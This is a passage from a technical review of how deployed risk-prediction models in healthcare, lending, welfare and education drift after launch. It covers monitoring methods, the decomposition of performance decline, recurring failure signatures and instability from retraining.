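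Whether a higher AUC indicates harm or benefit depends on the rule and on what doctors did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination for a simple setting with one yes-or-no input:

| Whom doctors treat under the new rule | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
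| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The table relies on treatment changing for only one of the two groups and on the mix of patients staying the same. If the AUC then rises, the groups' outcomes have moved apart, so either the group with the better outlook has improved or the other has got worse. The table is a poor guide to most deployments, because real hospitals rarely treated everyone or nobody before introducing a model, and models have many inputs. It does prove that the AUC alone can't establish whether a model helps. In the researchers' simulations, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC, even without extreme treatment effects.

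They also prove, in the same setting, that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed nobody's expected outcome. For each kind of patient, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference. A hospital that wants a model to improve care should therefore expect the model's calibration among all patients to fail.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial to find out whether a model helps. In such a trial, randomly chosen caregivers can see the model's scores and others can't, and the difference in their patients' outcomes measures the effect of using the model. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction gives weaker evidence, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

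### Monitoring patients who received standard care

A trial shows whether a model helped during the trial, but a hospital also needs to know whether the model's predictions still hold years later. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) is about models that predict what would happen under standard care. Feng and colleagues propose checking the predictions only on patients who received standard care, and comparing patients with the same score.

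Comparing complication rates at the same score matters because doctors' trust in a model can change. Suppose doctors at the hypothetical hospital at first treat 50 of the 100 high-risk patients. Among the 950 untreated patients, 12.1% have a complication. Later, doctors trust the model more and treat 90 of the high-risk patients, and the rate among the 910 untreated patients falls to 10.4%. The risk at each score has not changed, but the untreated group includes fewer high-risk patients.

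The approach is valid under either of two assumptions:

- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. This holds, for example, if doctors decide by the score alone. If they also use other recorded facts, such as age, the hospital can compare patients who match on those too.
- **Time-constant selection bias.** Doctors may pick the sicker patients at each score, but the resulting error stays the same over time. If untreated patients with a score of 50% have a true average risk of 40%, and the average for all patients with that score is 50%, the gap is 10 points. A rise from 40% to 52% among the untreated then implies a rise from 50% to 62% for everyone.

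The outcomes cannot confirm either assumption, because nobody sees what would have happened to treated patients without treatment. Both could fail if a doctor starts to notice a warning sign that is missing from the records.

Feng and colleagues use a form of the CUSUM chart. Let Yᵢ be 1 if untreated patient i has the outcome and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be the risk that earlier patients with the same score had. In its simplest form, the chart shows

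C(t) = maximum over starting points s of |Σ (Yᵢ − pᵢ)|, summed from patient s to patient t

The chart tests every possible starting point, so staff don't need to know when the change began. The full version also adds up differences weighted by the score, to detect changes that affect only high or low scores. To set the alarm limit, the researchers keep the patients' actual scores, simulate many series of outcomes in which no change occurs, and choose a limit that these series rarely cross.

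In simulations, the method usually detected changes sooner than the alternatives. But when the change was largest among high-risk patients, detection took longer the more doctors trusted the model, because they left fewer of those patients untreated. An alternative method based on weighting detected no change when trust was high, even with the true probabilities of treatment.

They also used past records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco, to simulate monitoring a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation. They fitted the model to data from January 2018 to May 2019 and began monitoring in December 2019. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020. The researchers offer three possible explanations: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and infections had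 affected patients' health. The chart doesn't show which is correct. A new drug policy could also have changed which patients remained untreated at a given score, which would violate the analysis's assumption of conditional exchangeability.

When the researchers instead refitted the model continually and monitored it from October 2020, the chart raised no alarm. The model's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, still close to guessing. The chart monitors calibration, so a hospital could not use it to detect that a model ranks patients little better than chance.

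### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Feng and colleagues' alarm limits cover the whole monitoring period, whereas an ordinary test is designed for a single look at the data. False alarms add up over repeated tests, as they do over tests of many inputs. If nothing changes, monthly tests at the 5% level have an 84% chance of raising at least one false alarm within three years. Testing all outcomes collected so far lowers this chance somewhat, because each test then shares most of its data with the one before. But it still reaches about 25% after 20 evenly spaced tests and 32% after 50, and it keeps rising.

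An ordinary 95% lower bound on a model's error rate has a 5% chance of being too high at each check, so the chance that it is too high at least once grows with repeated checks. A time-uniform bound keeps that chance to at most 5%, however many checks are made.

A simple way to build one is to divide the 5% among all future checks. Check number t gets 5%/(t(t + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first check, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. However long the series continues, these shares never add up to more than 5%. For an error rate based on t independent outcomes, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin to subtract from the observed rate:

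margin = √(ln(1/a) / 2t)

where a is the permitted chance of a mistake at that check. After 500 outcomes, a single test with a = 5% needs a margin of 5.5 percentage points. A monitor that has checked after every outcome needs 12.4 points, so it takes longer to detect a real decline.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a tighter bound that takes account of how much the errors vary. They build on supervised risk monitoring, which Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced in 2022. It raises an alarm when

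lower bound on average error since launch > upper bound on original error + tolerance

The tolerance is the increase the organisation will accept, so harmless shifts don't trigger an alarm. However, an average since launch responds slowly after a long good period. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 600 days and then jumps to 20%, with a tolerance of 5 points. The average doesn't reach 15% until day 1,200, and the alarm comes even later.

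### Combining a few true outcomes with many predicted ones

True outcomes are often scarce, so Zhang and colleagues add predicted ones. A second model guesses the outcomes of people whose true outcome is unknown, and the monitor calculates the first model's error as if those guesses were right. It then uses the people with known outcomes to correct for the second model's mistakes:

estimated error = η × (error against guesses, outcomes unknown) + (error against true outcomes) − η × (error against guesses, outcomes known)

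The weight η determines how much the estimate relies on guesses. Suppose η is 1 and the model's error rate, measured against the guesses, is 12% among people with unknown outcomes. Among people with known outcomes, it is 11% against the guesses and 16% against the true outcomes. The guesses understate the error in this second group by 5 points, so the estimate adds 5 points to the 12%, giving 17%.

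The estimate is right on average even if the guesses are poor, because the correction removes their bias. Good guesses make the estimate more precise, which allows a narrower margin and an earlier alarm. The monitor sets η from past data, and η falls towards zero if the guesses are useless.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 1 true label and 15 predicted labels at each step. When they gradually added noise to photographs, an image classifier's error passed the permitted level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for the method that used only true labels. A monitor that used only unlabelled data never raised an alarm. In another test, a small language model received harder questions from step 200, and its error passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method that used only true labels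 did so at about step 530. When a stronger model predicted the labels, the new method raised an alarm at about step 450.

Predicted labels shortened the delay by roughly a fifth for photographs and an eighth for questions. These gains are modest, and the researchers allowed a total false-alarm risk of up to 25%. They tested the method on images, questions and telecommunications signals, but not on scores that rank people. The guarantee needs no assumption about the second model, but it requires the people with known outcomes to be a random sample of everyone scored, and approved borrowers and investigated welfare applicants are not random samples. The method also works only for error measures that can be averaged over individuals, which excludes the AUC.

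### Splitting a decline into three parts

After confirming a decline, staff need to know whether to reweight old data, collect new data or look for a missing input. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides an increase in average error into three parts: the part due to more hard cases of kinds common in the training data, the part due to changed relationships between inputs and outcome, and the part due to cases that were rare or absent in the training data.

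They compare the old and new relationships on a shared population, made up of the kinds of people who are common in both datasets. If a kind of person x makes up a share p(x) of the old data and q(x) of the new data, its share of the shared population is proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Suppose there are only two kinds of case:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
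| Share of old data | 80% | 20% | |
| Share of new data | 40% | 60% | |
| Share of shared population | 64% | 36% | |
| Old error rate | 10% | 30% | 14% on the old data |
| New error rate | 10% | 40% | 28% on the new data |

The average error has risen by 14 percentage points. The method moves from the old data to the new in three steps:

1. Keep the old error rates but switch to the shared population. The error rises from 14% to 17.2%, so 3.2 points come from harder but familiar cases.
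2. Keep the shared population but switch to the new error rates. The error rises to 20.8%, so 3.6 points come from changed relationships.
3. Keep the new error rates but switch to the new population. The error rises to 28%, so 7.2 points come from cases that were rarer in the old data.

With many inputs, analysts can't calculate p and q directly, so they train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, as in the tests on inputs. If there are equal numbers of old and new records, each record's weight is its predicted chance of belonging to the other period, so records that clearly belong to one period get little weight.

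Cai and colleagues tried this on models that use US census data to predict whether someone has a job. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each part accounted for.

| Training data | Tested on | Harder but familiar | Changed relationships | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people aged 25 or under | All ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
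| Too many people aged 25 or under | All ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The researchers had deliberately built the West Virginia model without education, which affects employment and differs between the states. Adding education and refitting the model on West Virginia data raised its accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. More data from all ages raised the accuracy of the model trained only on young people from 66% to 73%. Reweighting the existing data was enough to raise the accuracy of the model trained on too many young people from 69% to 80%, although the method had attributed most of that model's loss to unfamiliar cases. The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar cases, which Cai and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary, is therefore only a rough guide to the remedy.

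The size of the other part also depends on the choice of population. In the hypothetical example, a simpler method that applies the old error rates directly to the new population would attribute 8 points to the change in mix and 6 to changed relationships, instead of 10.4 and 3.6. Both calculations are correct, but they measure the change in relationships on different people.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from that simpler split but looks for subgroups in which performance has dropped sharply. If overall accuracy falls only from 85% to 83%, but the whole fall occurs among a tenth of patients, their accuracy has fallen by 20 points. The method first tests whether performance has dropped sharply in any sufficiently large subgroup. It then tests whether a change in a few inputs could explain the drop. It lists every explanation that the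 data do not rule out, so a small dataset may leave many on the list, and an expert still has to check them.

### A stepwise test for credit models

Lenders often judge a model by how well it ranks borrowers, which Cai and colleagues' method can't decompose because it handles only errors averaged over individuals. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) names the AUC as a measure to which such methods have yet to be extended. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes a simpler procedure for the KS statistic, a measure of ranking common in lending. It is the largest gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at any cut-off:

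KS = maximum over t of |h(t) − f(t)|

Wang, who checks models at Citigroup, asks four questions in order:

1. Could chance explain the fall? Analysts resample the borrowers many times and continue only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below a limit, such as a fall of 20%.
2. Has the mix of products or sales channels changed? They remove products that exist in only one period and reweight the old loans to match the new mix.
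3. Have borrowers' inputs changed? They reweight the old loans again, using a classifier that distinguishes old borrowers from new ones.
4. Does a large fall remain? If so, they treat it as a weakness of the model.

After the second and third steps, the analysts stop if the remaining fall is within the limit. In one simulation, high-risk borrowers rose from 35% to 75% of the portfolio and the KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old loans gave a KS of 20.7%, so the change in borrowers explained the fall. In another simulation, the inputs stayed the same but the scores separated borrowers less well. The KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, but reweighting gave 75.4%, so the procedure correctly attributed the fall to the model.

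Each of these simulations had a clear cause, and Wang didn't test the procedure on real loans. In the simulation with unchanged inputs, the classifier told old borrowers from new with an AUC of 0.644, when the correct value was 0.5. Wang considers this close to uninformative, but an analyst who didn't know the inputs were unchanged could easily take it for a covariate shift.

The stopping rule can also cause analysts to miss a weakness in the model. Suppose the KS falls from 50% to 35%, a relative drop of 30%, and the change in products alone would have reduced it to 43%. The remaining relative drop, from 43% to 35%, is 19%. This is just within the 20% limit, so the analysts would stop without examining the model.

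Neither this procedure nor the one by Cai and colleagues can identify why a relationship changed. The West Virginia result came from a difference in an unrecorded input, although it looked like a concept shift. A new way of recording income or a change in which applicants a lender approves could produce the same result. In the hypothetical hospital, where the patients are the same with and without treatment, the decomposition would attribute the entire increase in error to changed relationships, although the cause was successful treatment. To tell these explanations apart, staff need information about how people made decisions and kept records.

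Wang lists recalibration as one remedy for the remaining fall in the KS, but recalibration can't restore the KS because it doesn't change the order of borrowers. Restoring the ranking requires better inputs or a refitted model.

### Older records and student retention

Refitting a model requires choosing how many years of records to use. Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *When the Past Misleads*, using 12 years of records from 23 community colleges in a southern US state. The data cover 1,307,789 students who first enrolled between autumn 2010 and autumn 2021. Their models predicted whether each student would return to the same college the following autumn.

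For each college, the researchers tested every model on students who entered in 2021. They trained the first model on the most recent earlier records, then added older records one year at a time, back to 2010. The older data made little difference to the AUC at some colleges and raised it modestly at others. At the rest, the AUC rose and then fell.

A simplified calculation shows why older records can both help and hurt. Suppose the true weight of an input drifts by d each year, and an estimate from one year of data has a variance of v. If a college pools the last m years, its estimate reflects the relationship as it was (m + 1)/2 years ago on average, so the expected squared error is

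(d(m + 1)/2)² + v/m

Using more years of records reduces the random error v/m but increases the error from outdated relationships. Old records help less at colleges with more students each year. If d is 0.02, the best choice is three years at a small college where v is 0.01, and one year at a larger college where v is 0.0009.

To measure concept shift, Yao and colleagues estimated each student's chance of returning from the share who returned among the students with the most similar inputs. They did this separately for the training and test data and measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A change in the mix of students (covariate shift) also changes the groups of similar students, so they used a random forest to predict the measure from covariate shift and removed the part it predicted. If the relationship between inputs and returning changed together with the mix of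 students, this step would also remove some real concept shift.

Across all the colleges and training periods, neither kind of shift had a significant main effect on the AUC. When the researchers divided the training sets into thirds by size, concept shift had a clear negative effect in the largest third, with a coefficient of −0.54. When there was little covariate shift, a rise of 0.1 in the concept-shift measure went with a drop of about 0.05 in the AUC. This fits the idea that outdated relationships matter most when random error is small, but the researchers looked at the thirds only after finding no effect overall.

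They also report that the two kinds of shift compounded each other in large training sets. But their model of the AUC had a positive coefficient for the combination, which means that concept shift did less damage when the mix of students had also changed. In their simulations, too, the AUC fell less under both kinds of shift than under concept shift alone.

The effects also differed between groups. Yao and colleagues compared four groups of students, defined by gender and by whether they belonged to an underrepresented racial or ethnic minority. No group consistently fared worst across the colleges. But at colleges where concept shift differed more between groups, the AUC also differed more between them. Differences in covariate shift had no clear effect.

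Their simulations suggest how older data could widen such a gap. When the link between inputs and outcome had changed for one group but not for another, adding older records lowered the AUC for the first group and raised it for the second. The older records reflected an outdated relationship for the first group but provided more relevant examples for the second. A college that checked only the overall AUC could miss both changes.

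Yao and colleagues could not determine in advance how many years of data a college should train on. They tested on a single entry year, which the pandemic may have made unusual. A college can compare different training periods on the most recent students whose outcomes are known, checking each group separately. However, those students will always have enrolled at least a year before the ones it is about to score.

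## Failure signatures that recur across the cases

An organisation needs outcome data and old records to separate the causes of a decline in a model's performance. Many organisations lack one or both, so they have to reason from the patterns they can see. The table compares the cases, with student loans and Allegheny County in separate rows.

| Case | What changed | First sign | What still looked normal | Missing evidence |
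|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests in Chicago | Offending, policing and the meaning of some family traits | Far fewer arrests than predicted | AUC, within its margin of error | A test on people already arrested |
| US mortgages | House prices, jobs and probably lenders' checks | More defaults than predicted | Credit scores and other recorded inputs | What lenders knew but did not record |
| Student loans | What "current" meant on a credit report | Low scores rose within a year | The formula, and files showing few late loans | Later defaults of people who reached the same score by different routes |
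| Allegheny County | Live queries returned false zeros | Inputs that disagreed with the records | The formula and most scores | Whether staff noticed the errors |
| Sepsis alerts | The mix of patients in spring 2020 | Twice the share of patients with an alert | The formula, and probably the AUC | Which of the extra alerts were right |
| Poverty scores | Family size, possessions and phone use | More aid places going to the wrong households | Recorded traits, which stayed as they were | Who became poor in a crisis |
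| Amsterdam | Applicants replaced people already under suspicion | More investigations and reversed group gaps | The fairness test before the pilot | Outcomes for people nobody flagged |

The first sign of failure was a worse ranking only in the poverty programmes, because researchers there had surveys to measure it with. In the other cases, it was a wrong total, a wrong input or an unexpected gap between groups. The Chicago and poverty researchers worked with old data, so their rows in the table list the clearest sign rather than a warning someone received at the time.

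### Wrong levels with the order largely kept

In one recurring pattern, the scores overestimate or underestimate how common the outcome is by a similar factor across the whole list, but the people at the top mostly stay there. The Chicago arrest models come close to this pattern. So do ageing poverty formulas, which can give badly wrong estimates of average consumption and still rank households fairly well.

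In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues trained three kinds of model on 134,804 LendingClub loans from 2013 and applied them to 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, so the predictions were much too low, but none of the AUCs fell.

A steady AUC could hide a change in the data if a new model would now rank borrowers much better than the old one. To test this, the researchers trained new models on four-fifths of the 2016 loans and compared them with the old models on the remaining fifth. The new models' AUCs were only 0.008 to 0.016 higher. The researchers also altered some 2016 outcomes to see how large a change this comparison could detect. The effect was clear only at the strongest setting, which altered 9% of the outcomes, and even then not for every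 kind of model. The comparison could therefore have missed a subtler change in the link between inputs and default.

Successful treatment and late outcomes can look similar, but treatment concentrates the error among the high-scoring people whom staff treated. The LendingClub data leave out loans that borrowers were still repaying, and Shoeibi and colleagues can't tell how much of the rise in defaults comes from this omission.

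A constant offset in one input also shifts every score by the same amount in log-odds. Staff can distinguish it from a base-rate shift by comparing the scores with the outcomes. An offset makes the average score jump at once while the outcomes don't change, whereas a base-rate shift moves the outcomes further than the scores.

### Whether calibration fails before ranking accuracy

Researchers often report that a model's probabilities go wrong before its ranking does. The best-known evidence is *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017), the nine-year study mentioned earlier of seven models fitted to 2003 admissions at US veterans' hospitals. All seven kept their ranking accuracy but came to predict too much kidney injury. The overprediction grew steadily for the regression models but stayed small for the random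 forest and the neural network. This overprediction closely followed changes in the rate of kidney injury. Because the models shared the same patients and the same falling rate, they are one case of calibration failing first, not seven. Guan and colleagues cite a similar decline in calibration for models of death within 30 days of admission to hospital.

The LendingClub audit supports the same conclusion. The average gap between predicted and observed default rates was 7 to 8 percentage points in 2016. Changing only the intercept reduced it to between 0.5 and 2.9 points, a fall of 64% to 93%. Much of that fall was a matter of arithmetic, because the default rate had risen by 7.7 points and the researchers chose the new intercept to make the average prediction equal the new rate. The remaining error is better evidence of whether only the level had changed, and it was small. The researchers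 also needed the 2016 outcomes to calculate the intercept, so a lender could not have made the same correction when it issued the loans.

Results are less uniform for models in daily use. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their cut-offs. Each cell in the table gives the values before launch, in the first six months and afterwards.

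| System | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: patients getting worse on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk of a bad outcome, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, the slope had clearly fallen within six months, while the AUC had hardly moved. System D is a counterexample, because its AUC fell by 0.03 in the same period while its slope was still compatible with 1. Its AUC eventually fell by 0.07.

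The slopes of A and B fell as more of their inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, were missing when the model ran. Missing inputs act much like random error, which lowers both the slope and the AUC. But missing data and miscalibration both grew over time, so their association doesn't prove that one caused the other. Staff also acted on these scores, and successfully treating high-scoring patients would lower the slope too.

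The strongest evidence against the claim comes from a study with a different aim. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built models of heart attack and stroke from the records of four million people in Britain. In a supplement, they tested one model on people who were still free of disease one to five years after their records began. They measured ranking with the C-statistic, a version of the AUC for outcomes that occur at different times. Between the first and fifth years, the C-statistic fell from 0.863 to 0.838 for women and from 0.845 to 0.814 for men. The average error in predicted risk rose only from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

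The researchers think it likely that many high-risk people had already fallen ill and left the group, so those who remained were more alike and harder to rank. This would be a covariate shift, not a fault in the model. It is probably only part of the explanation, because the group shrank by more than 40% between the two tests, far more than heart disease could account for when the median age at the start was about 35. Most people must have left for other reasons, such as moving to another doctor, and their departure could also have changed the range of risk. An error of 0.4 points is also not necessarily small, because the average five-year risk at that age is low.

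A model's ranking can also deteriorate until it is little better than chance. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues built imitations of commercial sepsis models from published lists of their inputs and trained them on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The AUC of one neural network fell from 0.729 on patients from 2008–2010 to 0.525 on patients from 2017–2019. They did not report calibration, so this result can't show whether ranking or calibration failed first.

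The studies' results differ because they involve different kinds of shift. Falling rates of kidney injury are roughly a base-rate shift, which does not change the AUC. A covariate shift can lower the AUC of a well-calibrated model, and noisier inputs worsen both AUC and calibration. "Calibration fails first" is therefore a fair description of places where the outcome has become rarer or more common, but a poor general rule. Which measure appears to fail first also depends on where an organisation sets its alarm levels, because a fall of 0.03 in AUC and a calibration error of 0.4 percentage points have no common unit.

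### A jump in the flagged share

In one failure signature, the share of people above a fixed cut-off rises or falls within days or weeks by more than its usual variation. Staff can see this without waiting for outcomes. The sepsis alerts of 2020 are the clearest case. Amsterdam's pilot also produced more investigations than before, and the share of student-loan borrowers with a subprime score fell when the government relabelled their loans.

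Four causes can produce the same jump:

- Low-risk people have stopped coming, which raises the share flagged but not the number.
- Each person receives more scores, for example during a longer hospital stay, and so has more chances to pass the cut-off.
- An input has changed in the way someone records or computes it.
- People really are at higher risk.

Staff can check for the first cause by counting flags as well as shares, and for the second by counting scores per person. For the other two, they can check which inputs raised the scores. If almost all of the increase comes from one input with one source, the change is more likely to be in the record than in the patients. If temperature, pulse and several blood tests have all changed, the patients are probably sicker.

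Checking a small sample of flags would show whether the extra ones are correct, which none of the evidence above does. In the sepsis case, precision could have fallen to 8% or risen to 23%, depending on how many of the extra alerts were false. If clinicians had reviewed 100 randomly chosen alerts from one of the worst weeks, they would probably have confirmed between 3 and 13 if precision was 8%, and between 15 and 31 if it was 23%.

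### Scores that move when behaviour does not, and the reverse

Scores can jump even when people's behavior hasn't changed, as happened to student-loan borrowers and some families in Allegheny County. A score can also stay the same after someone's life changes, such as when a proxy means test misses a lost job.

The Boston sepsis models failed partly because of a change in recording. In October 2015 the hospital switched to a new set of diagnosis codes. The 2008–2010 records used to train the models contained only the old codes, so patients with diabetes or heart failure now appeared to the models to have neither. When Yang and colleagues retrained the neural network without any diagnosis codes, its AUC fell only from 0.716 to 0.671 over the decade. A logistic regression's AUC fell by about 0.08 with or without the codes, so the code change was not the only cause. Staff had also begun to take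 fewer samples for infection early in a patient's stay. The study's definition of sepsis depends on the timing of those samples, so the average recorded start of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission.

A real change that coincides with a change in recording is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. During the pandemic, relief payments lowered defaults just as relabelling raised scores. Comparing the people whose records were relabelled with people unaffected by the relabelling, such as student-loan borrowers who had been current throughout 2019, helps separate the two effects. Timing also helps, because a new code or rule takes effect on a known date, while people's habits seldom change overnight.

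When scores fail to change as they should, checking the stored inputs won't help, because the inputs are correct for what they record. Staff need a new measurement from outside the system, such as a short survey of what a few hundred households ate last week.

### Bunching at a cut-off

Of the cases, only Colombia's poverty score clearly shows bunching, an excess of people just on the favourable side of a cut-off, but the conditions for it exist elsewhere. In Allegheny County, some call screeners reran the tool with slightly altered data to learn how it worked, though this is not evidence that they changed any family's score to get a particular decision.

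Honest processes can produce a similar pattern. If a formula adds whole points for a few traits, some totals are common and others rare, wherever the cut-off is. Interviewers may also stop filling in the form once a household clearly won't qualify, which removes households from the ineligible side of the cut-off without moving any across it.

Moving the cut-off can show whether a pile-up comes from the formula or from manipulation. A pile-up from the formula stays where it was, while one from manipulation follows the new cut-off once people know about it. To distinguish manipulation from unfinished forms, an agency can count households on both sides of the cut-off. Manipulation leaves an excess below it that roughly matches the shortfall above, whereas unfinished forms leave only the shortfall.

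### Errors concentrated where unrecorded information mattered

One failure signature is that a model's errors grow most among people about whom staff used to know more than the records contain. In the mortgage case, the shortfall for 2006 loans was about twice as large for borrowers who gave no proof of income, which fits the idea that lenders had stopped asking questions. Caseworkers' unrecorded impressions may have mattered in a similar way in Amsterdam.

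Riskier groups tend to have larger errors even when a change affects everyone equally, so comparing the size of errors between groups can mislead. If everyone's odds of default triple, a borrower with a predicted risk of 5% now has a risk of 14%, an error of 9 points. A borrower with a predicted risk of 20% now has a risk of 43%, an error of 23 points, although both predictions are as informative as before. Comparing errors in log-odds removes this effect, because tripling the odds raises every borrower's log-odds by the same amount.

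Comparing errors over time also helps. A group that was always hard to predict would have had larger errors from the start, but the gap between the two kinds of mortgage borrower first appeared in loans made in 2003. The most direct test is to collect the missing information again for a random sample, for example by interviewing some applicants as lenders once did, and see whether it predicts the model's errors.

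### Reversed group disparities

Amsterdam is the only case in which a group had fewer wrongful flags in tests but more in use. A correction could produce something similar in the Chicago models, where an intercept correction would have left predictions for children of first-generation immigrants far too low. In both cities, a correction based on an average or on one population would be wrong for a group in which the inputs related differently to the outcome.

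A reversal doesn't require any change in how the model treats people. Amsterdam's fairness measure, the false positive share (1 − π)f, also changes with the base rate π. Take two hypothetical groups whose false-alarm rates never change:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 25% |
| Base rate in tests | 60% | 20% |
| Wrongly flagged in tests | 16% | 20% |
| Base rate in use | 10% | 10% |
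| Wrongly flagged in use | 36% | 22.5% |

Group B fares worse in testing and Group A fares worse in use, only because the base rates have changed. A city can distinguish this from a real change in the model's errors by comparing false-alarm rates. That requires outcomes for people the model did not flag, so the city would have to check some of them at random. The same staff should judge flagged and unflagged cases without knowing which were flagged, because a change in their standards would also produce a reversal. With 1,600 applications, as in Amsterdam, chance remains a plausible explanation for the reversal.

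### A changed top of the list behind a modest change in AUC

A large change among the few people who get a place may barely affect the AUC. Suppose a programme has 500 places and ranks 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have the outcome.

| | People | With the outcome, before | With the outcome, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the list | 500 | 250 | 100 |
| Next band | 1,500 | 300 | 450 |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 450 | 450 |

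If the order within each band is random, the AUC falls only from 0.71 to 0.69, but precision among those who get a place falls from 50% to 20%.

A lower base rate can also reduce precision without much change in the AUC. The likelihood ratio of a flag can be used to distinguish this cause from the one in the example, where the ratio falls from 9 to 2.25. A base-rate shift would leave it at 9 for the same cut-off. A programme should therefore calculate precision and the likelihood ratio at the number of places it has, in addition to the AUC.

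The mortgage crisis probably changed who was at the top of lenders' lists in this way. In Chicago, the highest-risk quarters identified by models trained on different cohorts overlapped by only about half, but separately trained models can produce different rankings for a reason unrelated to social change.

### Different rankings with no shift at all

A number called the seed determines a neural network's random starting weights and the random order in which it processes its training records. Retraining the network with another seed gives a slightly different model, which may be just as accurate overall but score individuals differently. *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues, 2022) reports that repeated training runs on the same patient records gave significantly different results for individual patients, while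 overall measures of performance stayed stable.

In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) measured how large the effect can be. They trained each model 100 times and scored the same 10,000 simulated people each time. For each person, they found the range containing the middle 95% of the 100 predictions. The table gives the average width of that range for people with a true risk of 40% to 50%.

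| What differed between runs | Logistic regression | Neural network with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seed, with 500 training records | 0 points | 14 points |
| The sample of 500 training records | 26 points | 49 points |
| The sample of 5,000 training records | 8 points | 15 points |

The two kinds of model were almost equally accurate, at 73% to 74%. The seed doesn't affect the logistic regression, because its fitting method always reaches the same answer. With 500 records, changing the seed had less than a third of the effect of drawing new training data, although Miller and Blume describe the two effects as comparable in neural networks. For small samples, the choice of training records matters more than the seed, and it affects simple models too.

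Another measure of instability is how often two retrained models disagree about whether a person passes the cut-off. If 30% of the models flag someone, two models chosen at random disagree about that person 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. In data on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, the predictions varied most for patients at high risk, but their scores were so far above the cut-off of 7% that few decisions changed. The variation would have mattered more in a programme with places for only the riskiest few, which would have had to choose among these patients.

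Even small differences in scores change a short list noticeably. If the scores from two equally accurate models follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9, only about 69% of the people in one model's top tenth are also in the other's.

Random differences between models can also stay hidden until the data change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data. The researchers trained 15 models of kidney injury on the records of 703,782 US veterans, using three network designs and five random seeds for each. The models performed almost identically on ordinary test data. They then moved the records to a different time of day and removed blood tests that doctors don't need to diagnose kidney injury.

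Altering the records made performance worse on average and more varied between models. When two models differed only in their random seed, the altered records changed different numbers of their decisions, mostly for different patients. Some models evidently relied more than others on when and how staff order tests. Because the researchers altered the inputs, the experiment measures the effect of a data shift, unlike the work of Miller and Blume. So when one model fails at a new hospital, another from the same training process might have failed less, and part of the failure may be due to the seed.

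### The baseline a study needs

An organisation that keeps using one fixed model can set most of this aside, since the same inputs normally give the same score every time. The problem arises when someone fits a second model and treats the disagreement between the two lists as a sign of change. To rule out chance, a study should first measure how much two models disagree when nothing has changed:

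1. Draw two samples from the old period that have no people in common. Make them the same sizes as the old and new training sets, and give the second one the new period's base rate, because a rarer outcome makes a model noisier.
2. Fit a model to each sample, using the same method and inputs as in the real comparison, and different seeds.
3. Score one group of people who are in neither sample with both models, and record what share of the top they have in common.
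4. Repeat this about 100 times to find the usual range.
5. Measure the overlap between the real old and new models on people neither has seen, and see whether it lies below that range.

If there is too little old data for two full-sized samples, as in Chicago, researchers can shrink every training set by the same proportion, including those in the real comparison. Retraining on the same records with new seeds is not enough, because it misses the larger differences caused by who happens to be in the sample. Comparing several methods on one sample, as was done in Chicago, also misses these differences.

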